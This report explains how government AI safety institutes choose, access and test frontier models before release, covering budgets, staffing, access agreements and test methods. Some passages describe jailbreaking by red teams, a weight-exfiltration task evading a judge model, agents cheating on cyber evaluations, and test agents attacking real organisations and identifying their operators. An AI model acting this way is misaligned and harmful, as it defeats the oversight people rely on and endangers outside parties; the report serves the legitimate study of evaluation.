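# How government AI safety institutes choose which developers and models to test before release

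## What the institutes are and what a pre-deployment test involves

A pre-deployment test is an evaluation of an AI model by an outside body before the developer releases it. Governments began building teams to do this in 2023, so that officials would no longer depend on developers' own accounts of what a new model could do and what harm it might help someone cause. The three main public bodies in the field are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in the autumn of 2026) and the AI Office of the European Commission. Companies release far more models than these bodies can examine, so each body has to choose which to test, and its choices determine which developers' safety claims get an outside check.

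UK AISI and CAISI are research and testing bodies. They work with the consent of developers, and neither can block a release. The AI Office enforces the EU AI Act and can compel a company to cooperate.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on risks with security implications and would not address bias or free speech.

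The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* names six fields of risk in the institute's mandate: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that can serve both medicine and weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute describes its role towards companies as that of an "independent technical partner to labs". It presented the findings of its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, as data for decision-makers and not as policy recommendations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

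UK AISI receives models under voluntary agreements and has no legal power to demand them. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, for approved partners only, without giving the institute the model to test. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States. The institute regained access to new American models only in October, after ministers had lobbied Washington.

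### The US centre and its changing names

The American body has had three names in three years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement-science agency inside the Department of Commerce, established the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, based on an executive order by President Biden. The order also required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Donald Trump repealed it within hours of taking office. The institute continued to operate, but companies were no longer required to share the data.

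On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same", but the task list reproduced in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* shows a shift in emphasis towards national security. Commerce told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to assess adversary countries' AI systems, including for backdoors and other covert behaviour. That task gives the centre a reason to test models from developers that have no agreement with it.

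The limit to unclassified work has since loosened. NIST said on 5 May 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across government may take part.

On 29 September 2026, an executive order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Judging by the timing, the order probably led to the centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was in place by mid-October. The mandate on NIST's CAISSI page barely differs from the 2025 version. The centre is still industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, with "SI" in place of "AI".

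CAISI has no more legal power over a release than UK AISI has. It writes voluntary guidance, tests models that companies share with it, and advises the rest of the government. Other parts of the US government have acted more forcefully. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the Trump administration blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. CAISI's findings can therefore influence officials who have the power to restrict a release, though CAISI cannot do so itself.

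### Is CAISI moving to the White House?

On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to bring CAISI's leadership into the White House. According to the Reuters summary in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the plan covered three senior officials, not the whole centre, and the report did not name them. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The source was a single White House official, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

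Four weeks later, the Associated Press published *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, which PBS News carried on 8 November. In it, two anonymous former officials said that the government had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

CAISI still belongs to the Commerce Department. The Associated Press calls it a division of the department, and in late October FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* still placed it at NIST. A change in its reporting line is likely, since two news organisations with different sources describe one, but neither has produced a document and no official has confirmed it on the record. There is no evidence that the centre has been formally transferred.

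CAISI's formal place in government may matter less than who gives it instructions. A senior Commerce official told The Information that some six months before the October report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order on frontier models. The centre has also lacked a permanent head for months. Its director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Critics interviewed by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence,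 and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

More changes could come soon. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

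### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, inside its directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology. The Office gets its task from the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act's duties for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task and that other firms build into their products) have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026.

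The Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. A company that refuses to open its model to an evaluation risks a fine, whereas a company that turns down UK AISI or CAISI breaks no law. The Act does not require developers to get the Office's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so the Office can evaluate a model before or after its release. The term "pre-deployment test" therefore fits British and American practice better than European practice.

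### How a test runs

A test begins when a developer tells the institute that a model is nearing release and proposes a period in which evaluators can use it. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI tested before the public launch in September 2026. UK AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

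The institute then receives access to the model, and what it can learn depends on which version it gets. The version customers use has been trained to refuse dangerous requests and often has filters around it. If evaluators test only this version and it fails to produce a working cyberattack, they cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or refused to use it. NIST says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can assess capabilities thoroughly. Testing the ordinary version shows how well the safeguards hold. UK AISI's testers try to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safety rules across the board. The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, Computer Weekly reported, although they eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

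Testing combines automated tasks with human effort. UK AISI had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations by the time it wrote its research agenda, ranging in difficulty up to tasks that require roughly the skill of a security expert. They are quick to run on a new model, but the institute says they often fail to show the most a model can do when skilled people use it. So it adds "expert probing", in which teams of cyber and AI specialists work with the model directly to look for the upper limit of its abilities and measure how little human help it needs to finish a task.

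The method for criminal misuse is simpler. The institute wrote a set of requests for help with crimes, some openly harmful and some ambiguous, reworded them many times to build a large dataset, and tested a range of models on them. A language model then graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers suggests weak refusal training. The institute acknowledges that the tests measured only willingness to comply in single text exchanges, so they would miss cases where a user coaxes a model into helping over a long conversation.

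Chemical misuse is harder to score because a legitimate question and a dangerous one can look alike. DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and published in October 2026, consists of 600 realistic chemistry questions with ambiguous uses. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models that recognised a question as dual-use mostly answered it anyway, and they grew no more reluctant as the risk rose and the benefit fell. The questions are secret because models learn the answers to widely circulated tests and then look more capable than they are.

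Loss-of-control tests check whether a model could escape human oversight. UK AISI breaks this risk into smaller abilities and builds a task for each, often with mock websites and networks. Its self-replication benchmark has 50 tasks. In one, the model must copy out a model's parameters while doing a legitimate job, without being caught by a second model acting as a judge. Such agents act over many steps, so the final result can be misleading. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that checking whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way unless the evaluator reads the whole sequence of steps.

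After the tests, the institute reports to the developer. UK AISI describes any worrying capabilities and weak points in the safeguards, suggests fixes, and shares findings with other parts of the British government, the US government and national-security partners. In the United States, according to NIST, evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists from several agencies convened by CAISI. Publication has become rarer in the United States. The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The halt seems to apply mainly to assessments of particular models, since NIST's news list includes guidance on incident response under the centre's new name.

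The developer then decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, limit who gets the model, delay the launch or release the model as it stands. NIST speaks of "voluntary product improvements", and the developer does not have to make them. An institute may keep testing after release, but it cannot make the company wait for its results.

### Training compute, open-weight models and internal deployment

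Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard language model a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that the model learns, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that it processes in training. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. It is less tidy in practice, since the AI Act also counts later work meant to raise a model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic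 data.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so an institute can test it without an agreement with the developer. CAISI, for example, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Evaluators, like anyone else, can remove the model's safeguards. The developer cannot recall the parameters once they are public, so little can be done about that model if testing after release produces a worrying result.

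Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the model is later released to the public. Staff may use a model to write code or run experiments for months before customers see it, and a test timed to the public launch would come too late to prevent any harm in that period. In principle, the institutes can test models earlier. NIST says that CAISI's evaluations have included state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased.

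### The decisions inside "selection"

An institute chooses a developer, then one of the models that developer is building, then when to test it and how thoroughly. It can have an agreement with a company and still miss the company's most capable model, as UK AISI did with Mythos 5.1. It can get the right model too late to influence the launch, or get it in time but in an unfinished version that differs from the one customers receive. A day of automated tasks and several weeks of expert probing both count as a test, though they support very different conclusions. Of these choices, the institute has most say over how thoroughly it tests. Unless the weights are public, the developer controls when access begins and, where no law requires access, whether the institute gets it at all.

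## How much testing the institutes can do

UK AISI can probably carry out about a dozen thorough tests a year, and CAISI fewer if it relies on its own staff. These are estimates because, although the institutes have announced budgets and running totals of their tests, outsiders have to assume how much staff time a test takes. An institute that can examine only a dozen models closely has to give most releases a light test or none.

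### Budgets and staff

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 two years earlier, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports £360 million, which is the government's total backing rather than a yearly budget.

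In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The annual increase depends on how many years the money has to cover. Over three years it would be £40 million a year, or about 60%.

CAISI has far less money. Congress gave it $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2026, according to a letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). It also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, FedScoop reported in July in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by NIST budget officials, puts CAISI's base funding slightly higher, at $11.0 million. It describes a request to raise this to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027,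 partly to pay for testing of cyber, chemical and biological threats and for analysis of frontier Chinese models.

Members of both parties want to spend more, though they have not settled on a figure. A House committee unanimously advanced a bill that would give the centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because he could not yet say exactly what the centre would need. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) still put the centre's allocation at about $10 million a year on 30 November 2026, two months into the new fiscal year. That is roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

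Gates and Szakal give no headcount for CAISI. At an assumed cost of $250,000 per employee, including benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI therefore probably has fewer than 40 people on its payroll. It has also lost staff, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

The AI Office is harder to compare because testing is only part of its job. In May 2024 the Commission planned for the Office to have more than 140 staff, but these included lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants as well as technical experts. The Office's enforcement powers are only months old, so it has no testing record comparable to those of the other two bodies.

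### What the test counts include

The latest totals are "more than 30" for UK AISI and "more than 40" for CAISI, but they measure different things.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. The institute did not use all of its methods in every field, so the total does not mean 30 full tests. The total also covers more than pre-deployment tests, since the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes testing both before and after release.

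CAISI's figure dates from 5 May 2026, when it announced new agreements with developers. The figure counts evaluations, so CAISI may have counted a model twice if it tested both an early version and the released one. The total includes pre-deployment evaluations, post-deployment assessments and some work on models that remain unreleased, but NIST gave no breakdown. CAISI has since stopped publishing its model assessments, so outsiders cannot update the total by counting its reports.

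The two totals also don't add up to 70 different models, because both almost certainly include Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the institutes tested jointly in late 2024.

The totals work out at roughly 15 models a year for UK AISI and 16 evaluations a year for CAISI. UK AISI's budget pays for research on subjects such as persuasion and grants to outside researchers as well as testing. CAISI's budget also pays for voluntary guidance, and probably does not cover the time of evaluators from other agencies. Dividing the budgets by the testing rates gives about £4.4 million per British test and $600,000 per American one, but for these reasons neither figure is the real cost of a test.

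### What makes a test expensive

Some of the work of testing, such as building a set of tasks, is done once and used for many models. UK AISI's chemistry and biology tests include two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. As a baseline, the institute had specialists, mostly with PhDs, answer them, and they scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. The institute can reuse both the questions and the baseline for each new model.

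Tasks become less useful for testing as models improve. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks. By late 2025 they completed half of them, and one had finished tasks that normally require ten years of experience. A test that every new model passes cannot show which one is more dangerous, so the institute has to keep building harder tests. One of its newer tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Developing tests with an outside partner can also be slow. CAISI and Scale AI announced their partnership in February 2025, and its first product, the DualChem chemistry test, came out 20 months later, FedScoop reported.

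Other costs recur with every model, and the largest is probably expert labour. Safeguards take more labour to test as developers improve them. UK AISI found that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. In spring 2026, its red team, the specialists who attack a model's defences, needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute also runs human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. These studies require volunteers and may take longer than a developer's schedule allows before launch.

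Evaluators also have to check whether an agent got its score by cheating. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, according to the list of posts in its *Updates on AISI's work*. An agent that finds a shortcut to the answer can get credit for an attack it never carried out. To catch this, evaluators have to read through runs that can be very long. The institute has since released Transect, a tool to help them find the parts that need close reading.

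Specialists in this work are scarce, and governments pay much less than AI companies. The New York Times reported that UK AISI pays employees other than senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Kratsios told the House hearing that CAISI has the same difficulty and needs to be able to recruit people for "tours of duty". More money would help, but neither institute could double its testing staff quickly.

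Secure facilities add to the cost of testing. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on). On 1 October the institute described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Its engineers had an earlier warning in April, when an agent in an isolated environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. Containing such agents takes some of engineers' time away from tests. Classified testing, which CAISI's agreements allow, also requires cleared staff and suitable premises.

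Testing has to fit the developer's timetable. UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. The institute may have had access before the announcement, so the test may have taken longer than six days. But an evaluator who finds something odd near the end of testing has little time to investigate, and companies give the institute no information about how they trained their top models, which might help explain the finding.

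### Higher computing limits change the results

In mid-2026 UK AISI reported that a model's measured capability depends partly on how much computing the evaluator lets it use. An AI agent generates text to reason and issue commands, then reads the results and tries again. Evaluators normally cap the number of tokens an agent may use in one attempt. If it reaches the cap before it finishes, the attempt counts as a failure, even if the agent would have solved the task with a little more work.

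When the institute raised the caps, agents' measured capability changed, as did the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the frontier appeared to advance. Earlier work with Irregular, an AI security company, had also suggested that recent models need large token budgets to show what they can do in cyber tasks. The institute warned that cheaper tests can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

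The effect on cost is easy to see from a simple formula:

computing cost ≤ tasks × attempts per task × token cap × price per token

Suppose a cyber test has 100 tasks and evaluators run each one ten times, as UK AISI usually did in its Trends Report. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the tokens for one model would cost at most $5,000 with a cap of one million per attempt, or $250,000 with a cap of 50 million. The actual bill would be lower because successful attempts stop early, and a developer might supply the tokens free during a pre-deployment test. The runs would still take up scarce time before launch.

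Evaluators may also have to pay to retest older models. If they raise the cap only for the newest model, part of its apparent improvement will come from the larger budget, so a fair comparison requires running its predecessors again under the same cap.

Institutes can reduce testing by running fewer attempts at each task, but this makes the results less reliable. If a model succeeds with probability p and evaluators run n attempts, the standard error of the measured success rate is √(p(1−p)/n). With ten attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. Halving it takes 40 attempts. A few attempts are enough for a task that the model almost always passes or almost always fails. UK AISI's open-source tool optstop therefore keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they have settled.

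When a model fails a hard task under a low cap, the evaluator has to run longer, more expensive attempts or accept that the failure may be weak evidence about the model's ability.

### An illustrative capacity calculation

The table estimates how many full tests UK AISI could complete in a year. The staff figure comes from the institute, and the other inputs are assumptions. A "full test" means teams of five work on a model in each of four fields: cyber misuse, chemical and biological misuse, safeguards, and loss of control.

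| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical staff | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share who test specific models | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Working weeks a year | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Share of their time spent running tests, not building tasks and tools | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Length of a test, in weeks | 6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Evaluator-weeks per full test | 120 | 80 | 50 |
| **Full tests a year** | **about 4** | **11** | **about 32** |

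In the central case, 40 evaluators provide 1,760 working weeks a year and spend half of them, 880, running tests. At 80 evaluator-weeks per test, that is enough to test 11 models a year.

UK AISI tested about 15 models a year, more than the central estimate, although it had far fewer than 100 technical staff for much of that period. Many of those tests were therefore probably narrower than the full test defined here. If CAISI had 40 employees who all spent half their working time testing models, it could complete 11 full tests a year, fewer than the 16 evaluations it averaged. Either many of its evaluations covered a single field or other agencies did much of the work.

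The share of the field this covers depends on which models count. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* listed 58 notable models for 2024: 40 from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe. The central estimate of eleven tests would cover about a fifth of them, and the high estimate just over half. That list is old, and it includes models that do not need a security test. In October 2026, Scale ran DualChem on a narrower group of roughly 30 frontier models. Eleven tests would cover just over a third of that group. Only the high estimate would cover all of it, and only if no developer released a new version during the year.

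Annual totals also do not account for timing, and developers' launches can fall close together. Each full test in this example occupies 20 people, so the 40 evaluators in the central case could run two tests at once only by stopping all work on new tasks. If UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in the same month, it would have had to shorten a test or skip one.

### How the institutes share the work

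The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. This lets each institute use the other's specialists and test tasks. They were still working together in July 2026, when they published a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They save the most work when each tests for different risks. If both run a full set of tests on the same model, the findings are more reliable, but another model may go untested.

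Other governments can share only some of the testing because the most capable models are the hardest to get. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore all have institutes, and an international network of institutes works on common methods. UK AISI signed a partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026. But UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing in April, so its partners could not have shared the work on that model unless Anthropic had given them access too.

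Contractors can supply specialist tasks without using up much staff time. UK AISI has offered bounties for new evaluations, and it gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that others can build tests it can use. The AI Office buys such help on a larger scale. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million, roughly what CAISI receives in a year, for help evaluating general-purpose models, with separate lots for risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The contracts allow the Office to begin testing before it has hired a full team, though its staff still need enough expertise to judge the contractors' work.

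Private evaluators could add the most capacity, but many have commercial ties to the companies whose models they test. Scale builds tests for CAISI and sells services to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on developers' own evaluations or on vendors that the developers choose. This is overstated, because UK AISI and CAISI also test models, but the objection is sound for models that neither institute tests. A private test can replace a government one only if the evaluator is free to report bad results and does not depend on the developer for its next contract.

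The British institute is taking on more work. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered its expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute is also due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Unless it hires quickly, the people who test new models will have to do much of this work.

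## Access agreements and who signs them

An institute usually starts testing a developer's models after the developer signs an access agreement. The developer still decides what to supply for each model and when, unless the model's weights are public. The AI Office has legal powers instead, although companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice that covers access for outside evaluators.

### From Bletchley to the agreements of May 2026

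In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley summit that November more developers, including Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, joined a group of governments in a statement that gave states a role in testing new models before and after release. The statement had no legal force and did not specify what counted as access, how long before a launch a company should grant it, or what would happen if a company did not. The better-known Bletchley Declaration, which only governments signed, was no more specific. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note that the declaration made evaluations a key part of AI governance but that evaluators still do not always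 share their methods.

Within six months the promise looked weak. In April 2024 Politico reported, relying largely on unnamed sources, that Google DeepMind was the only major developer that had let the British institute test a model before release. OpenAI and Meta were preparing to launch models without giving it that access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not satisfy separate testers in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Two years later Meta still had no agreement with the American institute.

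Access then improved when Anthropic gave UK AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in June 2024. UK AISI shared its results with the US institute. On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to offer the companies safety feedback together with UK AISI.

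CAISI inherited both agreements. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identifies the renegotiated deals as those with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also points out that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos, was considering a mandatory review of models before release. Companies that expected compulsory testing had an extra reason to agree to voluntary testing, though none of them gave this as a motive.

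Anthropic kept its agreement with CAISI through an open conflict with other parts of the government. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its models' limits on autonomous weapons. The CAISI director who lost his job in April was a former Anthropic researcher, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials had worried about his ties to the company. The agreements depend on CAISI's survival, and the centre still has no permanent basis in law. Congress has considered bills to give it one but has passed none.

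### Who has signed

CAISI's announcements name five developers. UK AISI's partners are harder to list, because it announces some partnerships and reveals others only when it reports on a test.

| Developer | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes; supplied GPT-6 Astra before its public release | Yes, since August 2024 |
| Anthropic | Yes, but did not supply Mythos 5.1 | Yes, since August 2024 |
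| Google DeepMind | Yes; supplied Gemini 4 Argon | Yes, since May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes, since May 2026 | Yes, since May 2026 |
| xAI | None publicly known | Yes, since May 2026 |
| Meta | None publicly known | Hoped in June 2026 to sign "soon" |
| Amazon | None publicly known | None publicly known |
| Nvidia | None publicly known | None publicly known |
| Mistral | None publicly known | None publicly known |

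Microsoft announced its British agreement at the same time as its American one, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said the testing would help Microsoft stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks.

Meta is the most important company missing from the American list. The New York Times reported on 23 June 2026, citing four people familiar with the request, that the administration had been pressing Meta by email to submit its models, and called it the only major American developer without an agreement. Meta did not dispute this. The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* recorded that the company told Reuters it was "working through the details". No signature appears to have been announced since. Seven weeks before the New York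 Times report, Tom's Hardware had written that every major American frontier lab was taking part, a count that left Meta out. Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* noted that Muse Spark, Meta's model at the time, was somewhat weaker than its rivals, which may be one reason for the omission. Whether the list of voluntary signatories looks complete depends on which companies an observer counts as frontier developers.

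Amazon and Mistral both took part in the Bletchley testing statement and signed the EU code of practice in 2025, which Meta refused to sign. Neither step gives UK AISI or CAISI a right to test the two companies' models. Mistral and Nvidia publish the weights of many of their models, so the institutes can examine those models after release. Amazon keeps its Nova models closed, so without an agreement an institute can test them only as a paying customer would, with all the safeguards in place.

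### What the agreements cover and what is secret

The public knows the agreements mainly through press releases. The British government has published broad memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these deal largely with investment and the use of AI in public services. Neither institute appears to have published the detailed terms under which it receives models.

NIST's summary of the American agreements describes what they allow, including classified testing and feedback for developers, but gives little detail about what they require. NIST says the agreements "enable" evaluation and "support" classified testing, and that developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. Handing over such models is a common practice that developers may be free to stop. NIST does not say that a company must submit every model, or submit any model by a particular date.

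The missing terms would answer most of the questions about selection. Outsiders do not know who decides whether a new model is important enough to test, how many days the testers get, or whether the company must send the final version. They also do not know whether CAISI may publish its findings without the developer's consent, which foreign institutes may see the results, or how much notice either side must give to end the arrangement. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published description of the testers' access would help anyone trying to steal a model, but deadlines and publication rights are much less sensitive.

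The stated purpose of the agreements has also changed. In 2024 the US institute presented them as a way to study safety risks and how to reduce them. In its 2026 announcement, NIST added that they give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition". A developer that submits a model now also gives the government information about how far ahead of foreign rivals it is.

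### How depth of access changes a test

Two institutes can test the same model and reach different conclusions because one had more access to it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

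With black-box access, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with the reasoning it writes before answering. Charnock and colleagues also include access to versions without refusal training or with the safety filters switched off. Evaluators may therefore have only black-box access to the reduced-safeguard models that NIST mentions. Testing such models can still reveal a great deal. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attack. With their safeguards disabled, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target system in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

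Sampling answers is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of seeing one, and needs about 30,000 answers to raise that chance to 95%. If a company released the model to millions of users, it would give such an answer many times a day.

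Grey-box access lets evaluators see log-probabilities, which express how likely the model is to produce each next token. By adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a dangerous answer, they can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. The calculation covers only that wording, so a model could still give the same advice in other words. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the evaluators' own data. A model that has learned to refuse may keep the underlying skill, and a little further training can bring it out. Charnock and colleagues therefore think fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do.

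With white-box access, evaluators can read a model's internal activity for signals associated with deception, or change that activity to see whether a hidden ability appears. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed. They also say that black-box methods are unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a specific input sets off. This matters for CAISI because Commerce told it to look for backdoors in foreign systems. CAISI can use white-box methods to do this on an open-weight model from China, but the published terms do not show whether it could do the same on a closed American one.

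Information about the model also affects what evaluators can conclude. If a model scores badly on a chemistry test, knowing what the developer filtered out of the training data helps evaluators tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Comparing results with the developer's own can reveal a mistake by either party. Charnock and colleagues describe a minimal form of this disclosure, in which OpenAI told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. METR had to trust the company's statement. UK AISI seems to get little information of this sort.

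Developers seem less willing to give evaluators time than any other part of access. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with a few weeks or less can usually find only the obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. UK AISI took five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy cybersecurity test, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported, and GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours. A team with one week could fit only three such runs back to back. It could run several at once, but if a network fault spoiled the first batch, it would have little time to fix the fault and start again.

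Longer tests cause delay, and a developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days, so the version evaluators examine can differ from the one customers receive.

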